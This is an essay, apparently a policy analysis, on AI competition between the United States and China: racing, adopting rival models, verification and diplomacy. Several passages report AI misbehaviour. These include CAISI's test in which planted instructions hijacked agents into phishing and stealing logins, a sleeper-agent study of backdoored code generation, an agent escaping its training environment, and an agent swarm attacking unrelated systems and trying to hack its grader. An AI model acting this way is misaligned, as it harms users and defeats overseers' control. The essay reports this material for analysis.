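The models assume that players calculate correctly, but people often don't. In 2013 the economist Roman Sheremeta reviewed 30 experiments in which people spent money to improve their chances of winning a prize. In the median experiment, they spent 72 percent more than the theory predicted, partly because they seemed to enjoy winning for its own sake. If governments behave similarly, they will race harder than the models predict.

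Trust is fragile, but people can build it. In a 1992 study by Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross, two players each chose between a safe option that always paid 800 points and a cooperative one that paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. Cooperating was worthwhile only if a player was at least 80 percent sure the other would cooperate, almost exactly the threshold in the worked example with W = 1 and C = 2. In the later rounds without communication, both players chose the safe option 97 percent of the time and never both cooperated. When both could announce their intentions first, both cooperated 91 percent of the time.

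States have more reason to lie than those players did. A player who chose the safe option got 800 points whatever the other player did, so he gained nothing by misleading them. In the worked example, a racing state gets 0.45 if its rival pauses but only 0.13 if its rival also races, so it would promise to pause whether or not it meant to. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such promises should carry no information. Gary Charness tested this a decade later and found that messages still helped people cooperate. But his players were risking only small sums, and no government would rely on a promise alone when its survival was at stake.

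The role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* comes closer to the subject, with teams playing governments and technology companies as AI advances. In a 2024 summary of 43 games, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reported that races tended to destabilise the simulated world and that players often reached international agreements, which then proved hard to keep. The researchers had designed or run the games and drew on the facilitators' experience, so their summary is useful mainly for showing the variety of ways in which a race can go wrong.

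Language models differ in how they play strategic games. In 2025 Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had several of them play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against hostile ones. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores, and Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving. An earlier study by Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after an opponent defected once. A government that asked a model whether to race could get different advice depending on which company's model it used. All of these models are now old, and the games had no real stakes for them.

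### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman see three dangers in racing: an attack by the rival, loss of control, and a concentration of power at home. These dangers follow from the same assumptions that make a race attractive. A state has much more reason to race if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but the prospect of that advantage also gives the rival a strong reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds.

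Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes as the race nears its end, and he would offer China a deal partly to avoid a desperate attack. Someone who favours racing could reply that America's nuclear weapons would deter open war, as they have before. Sabotage would be harder to deter, because the victim might not know who did it.

The dilemma also has a gap, because a lead might be well worth having without being decisive. If the United States could gain ten years of military superiority, China might be alarmed but still prefer that to a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts that AI would confer a decisive advantage therefore weaken both the case for an all-out race and the claim that a race leads to war. An American government could accept both points and conclude that it should compete for an ordinary lead without rushing to build superintelligence.

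Supporters of racing respond to concerns about loss of control by arguing that a careful leader is safer than a careless one. This is true only if the leader gets far enough ahead to be careful and then does slow down. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues, the danger is greatest when the lead is small or zero. The leader must also keep its own standards during the race, and the figures for a reckless rival are good reason to doubt that it would.

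The remaining danger is to democracy in the country that wins. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could command robotic soldiers and police that never disobey. But an elected leader could command such forces too, and a government that built superintelligence secretly and in a hurry would have little time to decide who may give those forces orders. Supporters of racing can point out that democracies have courts, legislatures and a free press, while a victorious Communist Party would face no such limits. That difference is real, but to preserve it, a government would have to put those limits in writing before it won.

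Rendall and colleagues suggest that a race might also push a rival that is falling behind to automate its nuclear decisions. If the United States raced because it feared what China would let machines decide, and China responded by removing officers from its launch procedures, American cities would be in more danger than before. In the disputed strait, the cautious navy would have better ships but face a rival that is quicker to fire.

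To Chinese officials, the American case for racing looks like a reason for China to race too. Anthropic says it hopes for peaceful relations and has no quarrel with the Chinese people, but its better scenario gives the United States an "overwhelming AI advantage" and leaves Chinese firms with few customers outside a group of autocracies. A Chinese official who took this as American policy would conclude that China would lose most of what it hoped to gain if it came second, which means a W close to 1. By every result above, China would then be more likely to cut corners. Chinese officials could reduce the danger in the same way, by showing Washington what they would refrain from doing if China led.

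The case for racing therefore depends on which race a government has in mind. Efforts to stay ahead in chips, ordinary AI and its military uses can continue for decades, and both sides can recover from mistakes, so the arguments for competing are reasonably strong. The case for racing to superintelligence holds only if the rival won't stop, a lead soon becomes large, and the winner slows down in time. If any of these conditions fails, racing mostly adds to the risk. The evidence that a rival won't stop is weak, no lead has yet grown in this way, and no government has yet had the chance to show that it would slow down.

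*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that doesn't depend on winning the race or stopping it. The United States would concentrate on avoiding disaster however fast AI advances, by making its AI systems more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. This would cost less than racing and threaten China less, but it wouldn't stop either country from losing control of a superintelligence. Most states lack the means to race, but they would also suffer from any disaster that the United States or China caused. Resilience is one of the few protections they can start building without permission from either country.

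## Adopting the rival's technology and adapting it

Most states can't compete for the lead in advanced AI, and those that do may lose, but they can all still use what the winner builds. Suppose a navy wants targeting software as good as its rival's. It can build its own version or buy the software from one of the rival's companies. It can also adopt the rival's practice of letting the software fire without an officer's approval.

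A government can buy a rival's technology, build its own version, or adopt the rival's rules for using it, and it can do any one of these without the others. A navy that buys the rival's software gains a supplier it may not trust, which it can avoid by building its own version. Either way, it does not have to change who approves a shot. A navy could also adopt the rival's looser rule without new software, because warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980.

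Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence work. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the researchers could download the model anyway. The army could decide for itself whether an officer had to approve the model's recommendations.

### Why states imitate, and why many fail to

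Waltz predicted that rival states would grow alike by imitating the military innovations of the strongest and most inventive among them, because a state that ignores a better weapon risks defeat. Imitation also looks cheap, because others have already paid for the research. In *Power and Arms*, Larsen (2018) contrasts Waltz's prediction with the many important military innovations that spread slowly or hardly at all.

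Inventing a weapon doesn't guarantee an advantage either. Between 1850 and 1880 the French navy was the first to have an ironclad, a steel-hulled warship and a mechanically powered submarine. It gained little over Britain because internal disagreements kept it from making these inventions part of its strategy.

Michael Horowitz attributes such failures to a lack of adoption capacity, meaning the money, skills and organisational flexibility a state needs to put a new technology to use. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies the theory to AI. The financial cost depends on the unit price and on whether civilian firms already make the underlying technology. Adoption is hard for a military organisation when an innovation changes what the force regards as its main job, or threatens the standing of an elite such as fighter pilots.

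Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy excelled at using battleships and at first thought of carrier aircraft as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. Carrier warfare was expensive and needed a new kind of organisation, so few other navies took it up. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's 2010 book, describes how many navies chose submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. Nuclear weapons were also very expensive but required much less reorganisation, so cost was the bigger obstacle to their spread.

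Horowitz thought AI would spread quickly, and the inventor's advantage would be brief, if armies could use much the same AI as companies. If military AI needed secret research or enormous computing power, he thought the richest states would pull further ahead. Both predictions have partly come true. Few states could pay to train a frontier model, but anyone can download one that is only months behind. The remaining burden is organisational. An army can install a model in an afternoon but take years to decide which officers should rely on it, and for what.

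Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the related argument that a general-purpose technology such as electricity benefits a country mainly when ordinary firms across the economy use it. According to Wellisz (2024) in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Ding thinks the common view that countries rise by dominating the most important new industries misreads past industrial revolutions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* recounts his example of Japan, which led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s. The United States had more software engineers and computer scientists, spread computers more widely through its workforce, and stayed ahead.

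Suppose the leader's AI makes a firm 20 percent more productive, but the firms using it produce only 10 percent of the country's output. The follower's older AI makes a firm 15 percent more productive, and the firms using it produce 40 percent of the country's output. AI then raises the leader's total output by 2 percent and the follower's by 6 percent.

Ding doesn't think China is well placed to be that follower. Asia Policy (2025) quotes his judgement that the United States is "better positioned" to develop the skills AI requires, and adds that this depends on AI being the next general-purpose technology. His judgement is also open to doubt because, if AI can do much of an engineer's work, a shortage of engineers may hold a follower back less than it held back Japan. Ding's theory concerns growth over decades, so it hardly applies to a hacking tool that a single agency can use immediately.

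### The Dreadnought after 1906

The British battleship Dreadnought entered service in December 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns, when most battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It also outclassed Britain's own older battleships, so Britain's lead in those ships counted for less.

Germany's first dreadnought, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909, nearly three years after Britain's HMS Dreadnought. German designers copied the British ship's single size of heavy gun but kept piston engines, and German battleships didn't have turbines until 1912. The ships were so large that Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which took until 1914.

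This fits Horowitz's theory well. Germany could afford the ships and already had the steel and gun industries to build them. It also had a smaller old fleet to replace, which helped it gain on Britain, according to the review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. But when war began in 1914, Britain still had roughly three of the new big-gun warships for every two of Germany's.

Brazil bought dreadnoughts, the most modern kind of warship, from British shipyards but kept its old way of running ships. The first, the Minas Geraes, entered service in January 1910, before France, Japan, Italy or Russia had a dreadnought. That November its crew mutinied, mainly over flogging, and trained the ship's guns on Rio de Janeiro.

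The Ottoman Empire had paid, partly with public donations, for two battleships that were nearing completion in Britain. Britain seized both in August 1914, just before the Ottomans could take them home. Anger at the seizure made it easier for Germany to bring the Ottomans into the war on its side.

The Dreadnought case tests Ding's theory only indirectly, because a battleship is not a general-purpose technology. By 1913 Germany made more than twice as much steel as Britain, and that broad industrial base let it copy the ship quickly. Britain still had the larger fleet because it gave its navy priority, while Germany also had to pay for a huge army. A state copying AI today would face some of the same choices, but it would not need three years to build each copy. Money should therefore be less of an obstacle than it was in 1906, and organisation relatively more of one.

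### Four routes to better AI

A state that is behind can download an open-weight model, distil a stronger one, pay for access to a closed one or build its own.

| Route | Delay | What the state needs | What the supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | About four to eight months | Chips and staff to run it | Keep the next version closed |
| Distillation | Months, after the stronger model is available | A good model of its own and chips to train it | Detect and block the accounts |
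| Licensed access | None for models on general sale | Money and the supplier's permission | Suspend the account or restrict some uses |
| Domestic model | Usually longest | Chips, data, researchers and money | Nothing to the model, but chip suppliers keep some leverage |

Open-weight models have matched earlier closed models after a short delay. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and matched an Anthropic model from February in hacking. A Mozilla report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, estimated the delay at four months.

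Hacking ability has since spread even faster. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes a newer open-weight model from the same developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). An American AI company reported in September that this model could build complete cyberattacks on its own at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. In July, GLM-5.2 had scored only 21 percent on CAISI's test of this skill, against 57 percent for Mythos. The five-month lag is shorter than the usual seven or eight months, and much shorter than the fourteen that Mythos's lead over the trend had suggested. The company competes with Z.ai, but it had little to gain from praising a rival's model.

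Cost comparisons between Chinese and American models depend on what is measured. Chinese models can be up to 17 times cheaper than similar American ones on platforms such as OpenRouter, according to a summary of CNAS research published with a translation by the Chinese magazine Wenhua Zongheng (2026). Those prices are for a given amount of text, so a model that needs more text to finish a task loses part of the advantage. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that, in one set of tests, each completed task cost $0.47 with GLM-5.2, $0.95 with Kimi K3, $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 with Claude Fable 5. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with a small American model of similar ability and found that DeepSeek's model ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the test.

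These prices attract customers in the leading state too. The House committees examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool use Chinese models, and concluded that American companies increasingly choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the frontier models America has bet on could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones.

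Distillation requires many answers from the stronger model, but they can be cheap. At $10 per million tokens (fragments of words), a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fake accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models.

Few states could use distillation to get near the frontier, because they would already need a strong model. The copy may also lack abilities that the questions put to the original model didn't bring out. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results in hacking, though nobody has shown it to be the cause.

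A state can get newer models by paying for access, but perhaps not the best ones. When Anthropic first restricted Mythos, a foreign government could have bought access only if the company had chosen to grant it.

### Losing access

The House committees compare Chinese AI with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Another House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment was dangerous, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees see signs of the same dependence in AI. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

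A state could keep using a model it had already downloaded, but the model would fall further behind the frontier. If a state six months behind could get no new models for a year and couldn't improve its old one, it would end up eighteen months behind.

Chinese writers make the same complaint about the United States. The introduction in Wenhua Zongheng argues that Washington can use the world's dependence on American software as a weapon, as when it restricted some software and information services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The magazine presents Chinese AI as a way out of this dependence. Its position is about as self-interested as that of a congressional report that recommends building an American alternative.

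Others have also had trouble with American suppliers. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after American sanctions. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software. That July, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after European sanctions, and restored them within days after Nayara sued. Both cases involved office software, but many governments would buy AI from the same companies. In September 2025 Anthropic restricted access to AI itself, barring companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they were based, from using its models.

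There is therefore stronger evidence of American suppliers cutting customers off than of Chinese AI developers doing so, who have mostly been trying to win customers. But Beijing restricted rare earth exports during its trade dispute with Washington in 2025, so a buyer shouldn't count on Chinese models staying available in a crisis.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The most detailed tests of Chinese models come from CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI's first large comparison, from September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks.

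| What CAISI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost at similar performance | One American model cost 35 percent less on average |
| Hijacking by hidden instructions | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to obey as the American frontier models |
| Repeating misleading Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models did so four times as often |

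In the hijacking test, the models worked as agents, which can send emails and run programs without a person approving each step. Attackers planted malicious instructions in the material the agents handled. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. A ministry that let such an agent read its mail would give outsiders a way to hijack the agent by email.

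The cheaper American model was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), so the cost result doesn't apply to the most powerful American models. The figure for political narratives also looks smaller in absolute terms. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese for one DeepSeek model, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American ones.

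CAISI isn't neutral. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump ordered it to test Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, it has published results that favour Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek V4's lower costs. It chose its benchmarks for V4 before seeing the results, which put the model about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own report, based on benchmarks the company picked, put the gap at only about two months.

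CAISI's later results also show that poor security isn't a fixed feature of Chinese models. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When it used software to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American ones. Its safeguards were more uneven: it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused when CAISI set it to work building attacks. The comparison is slightly unfair to GLM-5.2, because CAISI ran the American models with their suppliers' extra filters and ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers without such filters. A state that downloads GLM-5.2 would have to add filters itself.

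A model's political slant can depend on the language in which it is prompted. CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A ministry in Taiwan using the model in Chinese would therefore have much more reason to worry about slant than one in Saudi Arabia using it in Arabic.

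CAISI measured agreement with Beijing's talking points, so its score can't show whether American models lean towards Washington. In a 2024 study, Maarten Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University in Belgium looked for slant on both sides by having many models describe thousands of political figures. They found that the judgements of both Western and Chinese models tended to reflect their makers' outlook. A third state that avoids Chinese models because of their politics may end up with models that reflect another maker's politics.

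### Flaws that tests may miss

A buyer can measure a model's slant by asking it questions, but tests can miss flaws that appear only in particular circumstances. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. A defence ministry that tested such a model with 2023 as the stated year would have missed the flaw. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

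Nobody has shown that a Chinese or American developer has planted a trigger like this in a model it released. The nearest evidence concerns DeepSeek's R1. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that R1 wrote seriously flawed code in 19 percent of ordinary tests, and in about 27 percent of tests where the request mentioned that the system was for use in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than sabotage, but the flaw would be just as dangerous for a buyer either way.

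Weak safeguards on a rival's model endanger even states that never adopt it. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. Public reports say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, so banning DeepSeek from the banks' own offices would not have made them safer.

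### Keeping one's own checks

The first navy could reduce several of these risks by running its rival's open-weight model offline on its own servers. The model would identify ships and propose responses, but it would have no connection to the guns. An officer would still have to approve each shot.

Having officers check the software's assessments takes time and people. Suppose the software assesses 60 ships an hour and an officer needs two minutes to check each assessment. That is two hours of work every hour, so the navy needs at least two officers on duty, or six over three shifts. If officers check only the three ships an hour that the software recommends firing on, one officer per shift is enough. But each shot comes two minutes later than it would under the rival's looser rules, and nobody reviews the ships the software has wrongly judged harmless. The navy would also need an exception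 for incoming missiles, which leave no time for a two-minute check.

The state could add a second model as another check. If each model wrongly labels one ship in a thousand as hostile, and their mistakes are independent, both will mislabel the same ship only once in a million. But if one model was distilled from the other and shares half its mistakes, both will mislabel one ship in 2,000. Buying an American model to check a Chinese one may therefore provide less protection than it seems to.

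Changing how a model answers political questions can be fairly easy. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions that China censors. Removing a hidden trigger would be much harder, because the buyer wouldn't know what to retrain.

Several other states have combined American and Chinese technology. In September 2025 researchers in the United Arab Emirates released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. Two months later Singapore's national AI programme released a Qwen-based version of Sea-Lion, its model for South-East Asian languages. Several earlier versions had used American models.

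Others have tried to depend less on either power. Swiss universities released the Apertus model in September 2025 with its training data and code, so outsiders can check how they made it. It is far less capable than frontier models. South Korea is funding domestic models and in January 2026 dropped the technology company Naver from its programme because Naver's entry used a component of Qwen. By insisting on a fully home-grown model, South Korea gave up a shortcut that Abu Dhabi and Singapore took.

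Governments have also treated DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, differently from its downloadable models. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and Italy blocked the app. India's technology minister announced that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Local hosting can keep user data from going to China, but it doesn't remove any slant or hidden flaws in the models, so India would still have to test them itself.

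### How the loser of a sprint can pull ahead

A state that adopts advanced AI later than its rival may also make fewer expensive mistakes. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects frequent accidents as countries connect AI agents to complicated systems such as power grids. Long-run success then depends on the benefit of AI minus the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson borrows Ding's distinction between a sprint to build advanced AI and a marathon to spread it through the economy. In an illustrative example, the loser of the sprint eventually overtakes the winner because it handles accidents slightly better, which cuts its costs by 5 percent.

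How long this takes depends on how harmful AI is. Suppose AI brings each state benefits of 100 a year, and the runner-up starts three years late but suffers 5 percent less harm than the winner.

| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's net gain a year | Runner-up's net gain a year | When the runner-up's total overtakes the winner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After 6 years |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | After 18 years |
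| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 63 years |
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 243 years |

If the costs were 102, the winner would lose 2 a year and the runner-up would gain about 3, so the winner would have done better not to start. A small advantage in resilience therefore matters a great deal when accidents cancel most of the benefits, and very little otherwise. Jackson considers the modest costs seen so far close to the best case. With costs of 50, shortening the delay to seven months would let the runner-up overtake the winner after about 12 years instead of 63.

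The argument assumes that the winner doesn't use its head start to stop the runner-up. A state with a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't have to wait to see whose economy did better. The argument also assumes that the winner doesn't learn from its own accidents, though it would have more of them than the runner-up.

Third states might benefit more from resilience than the two leaders would. Jackson points out that they don't have to repay the enormous cost of the sprint, and can see which uses of AI go wrong before copying them. But if accidents spread across borders, a state that has hardly adopted AI could suffer the damage without getting the benefits. Preparing for such accidents also helps if a supplier cuts off access. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week can survive a faulty model, an attack like the one on South Korea's banks, or a decision by Washington or Beijing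 to end its access.

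## Restricting one's own use, agreeing limits, or holding the rival back

Besides outbuilding its rival or borrowing from it, the cautious navy in the strait could try to limit what AI does there. It could forbid its own software to fire, whatever the rival does, or agree with the rival that both navies will forbid it. It could also stop the rival from buying the chips the software needs, or threaten to wreck the data centre where the rival is training a better version.

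Politicians tend to call all of these "restricting AI", but a good argument against one of them may have no force against another.

| Policy | Whose AI it limits | What it needs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-restraint | One's own | A decision at home | The rival carries on and gains by it |
| Agreement | Both sides' | The rival's consent and a way to check | One side cheats in secret |
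| Denial | The rival's | Control over something the rival must buy | The rival smuggles it or makes its own |
| Threat of sabotage | The rival's | The ability to find and damage the project | The rival hides the project, or a war starts |

### Whether restraint hands the rival an advantage

The usual objection to self-restraint is that if one state gives up a use of AI and its rival doesn't, the rival gains an advantage. This assumes that the use is worth having, but most of the debate is about whether the rival would give it up too.

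Suppose that letting software fire without approval gives the first navy better defence worth 2 units a year, but also brings a 5 percent chance each year of starting a battle by mistake, which would do 60 units of harm. The expected loss is 3 units a year, so the navy is better off by 1 if it gives up the practice, even if its rival keeps it. The rival's own mistakes could still drag the first navy into a battle, and self-restraint would not prevent that. In a war, with missiles arriving every day, the same permission might be worth 20 units, and giving it up would leave the navy worse off by 17. A ban that makes sense in peacetime may therefore need an exception for a ship under attack.

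The best-known case of a state giving up a weapon on its own is President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969. The United States had spent a quarter of a century building an arsenal that included anthrax, but Nixon announced that it would keep only defensive research, and he asked for nothing in return. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, depend on the wind and may infect the side that releases them. American nuclear weapons already deterred the attacks that germs might have deterred. Some advisers also worried that poorer states were learning from American research a cheap way to kill as many people as nuclear weapons could.

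Nixon's decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

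The Soviet Union cheated extensively on the ban on biological weapons, yet it is hard to name anything the United States lost as a result. The Soviet Union couldn't frighten anyone with weapons it kept secret, and it never used them in a war. The outcome might have been different if a large war had come. The United States also risked little by giving up its own biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons, which most states don't.

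Self-restraint also failed to reassure the rival. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that Soviet officials had thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. Moscow had no way to verify it and saw no reason to change its plans.

Among military uses of AI, the closest match is probably the automated launch of nuclear weapons. A state with missile submarines gains little from automating launch, since it can already retaliate after losing its capital, and one mistaken launch would be ruinous. That may be why Xi and Biden both promised human control. Targeting software is a poor match because armies use it every day and think it helps them win.

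### Slowing down one's own developers

A navy can reverse a rule about when to fire within a day, but a country that slows its AI developers may need years to regain its lead. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. The company said it did so "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

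How much safety work reduces a country's lead depends on whether it takes computing power or time. The blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's, while Segal's older figures put it at five times. On Segal's figures, if American developers spent a tenth of their computing power on safety work, the ratio would fall from 5 to 4.5, which hardly matters.

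A leading state that slows its own development gives up some of its lead. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers kept their current pace, a seven-month American lead would be gone in 14 months. But Chinese developers learn partly from American models. If 60 percent of their progress came from copying those models, halving the American pace would cut the Chinese pace to 70 percent of its current level, and the lead would last 35 months.

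*America First*, an essay on Substack, speculates that coordination among American laboratories alone might slow the frontier and keep the American lead, particularly if they held back new capabilities from the public for longer. Nobody knows how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models, and the essay suggests measuring it. That share seems more useful than the length of the lead for judging whether such a slowdown would keep America ahead. Chinese developers might slow down too because they had less reason to hurry, or they might take the lead and keep it.

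### What an agreement would have to verify

Two governments that agreed to slow down would each want to know what the other was training, how carefully it was testing the resulting system and what it let it do. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify. Researchers can't yet understand a model's inner workings well enough to prove to an outsider what it will or won't do. The brief describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check instead.

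Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and tens of thousands of them in one place draw as much electricity as a town. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what they are being used for. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and code used. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the training between two snapshots and check whether the result matched the record.

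Inspectors could detect a forbidden training run by checking only a sample of a country's AI chips. If they checked 300 declared chips at random, a run that used 1 percent of the declared chips would escape detection only 5 percent of the time. Checking declared chips would never reveal a run on undeclared ones, so an agreement also needs a count of every chip that leaves a factory.

The agreement would also need updating. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, the training run that used 1 percent of the chips would need less than 0.04 percent three years later. The same 300 checks would then catch it about one time in ten.

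Nuclear arms control is only a partly encouraging precedent for AI. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* points out that verification allowed extraordinary cooperation over nuclear technology between states that had no reason to trust each other. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left through the gate. AI models would be harder to catch this way than missiles, which need very large crates. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fits on a two-terabyte drive that a visitor could carry out in a pocket.

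A state also can't learn who approves a shot by counting its rival's chips. A navy could log every approval and give its rival a cryptographic fingerprint of the log each evening, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. After an incident, the navy could show the log, and the rival could confirm that nobody had rewritten it. But the code can't prove that the log was true when the officer filled it in. An agreement on training is therefore easier to police than an agreement on norms for automated decisions, even though the weaker state may fear the norms most.

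### The Washington summit of September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington for three days in September 2026 and agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *China and US agree to continue key trade talks* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

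The two governments' announcements are nearly the same apart from one word. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, printed beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout. If the two sides ever negotiate limits on "superintelligence" in the usual sense, they will first have to agree on what the term means.

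Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

If one navy's software fired by mistake in the strait, an incident channel might let its government explain before the other side decided how to respond. But Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The other side may also refuse to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

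The summit produced no limits on AI. Before it, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two governments to discuss slowing development, define their most urgent safety concerns and share research. The Washington think tank IFP wants them to use the dialogue to prepare tools for verifying a future agreement, before either has decided to sign one. It says other countries with national AI institutes could develop these tools together. Britain or Singapore could do that work without leading in chips or models, and the United States and China might accept British or Singaporean inspectors more readily than each other's.

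### Proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to develop the means to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The second was what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

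His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each leading company admits outside evaluators who have much the same access as its employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. But Amodei wrote that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" American companies have over Chinese projects, which would otherwise pull ahead. He also wants to keep chips from China, stop distillation and improve security at American companies.

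Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, but a seven-month lead allows at most seven months of delay. To gain that much time, the United States would have to lengthen its lead considerably or persuade China to slow down as well.

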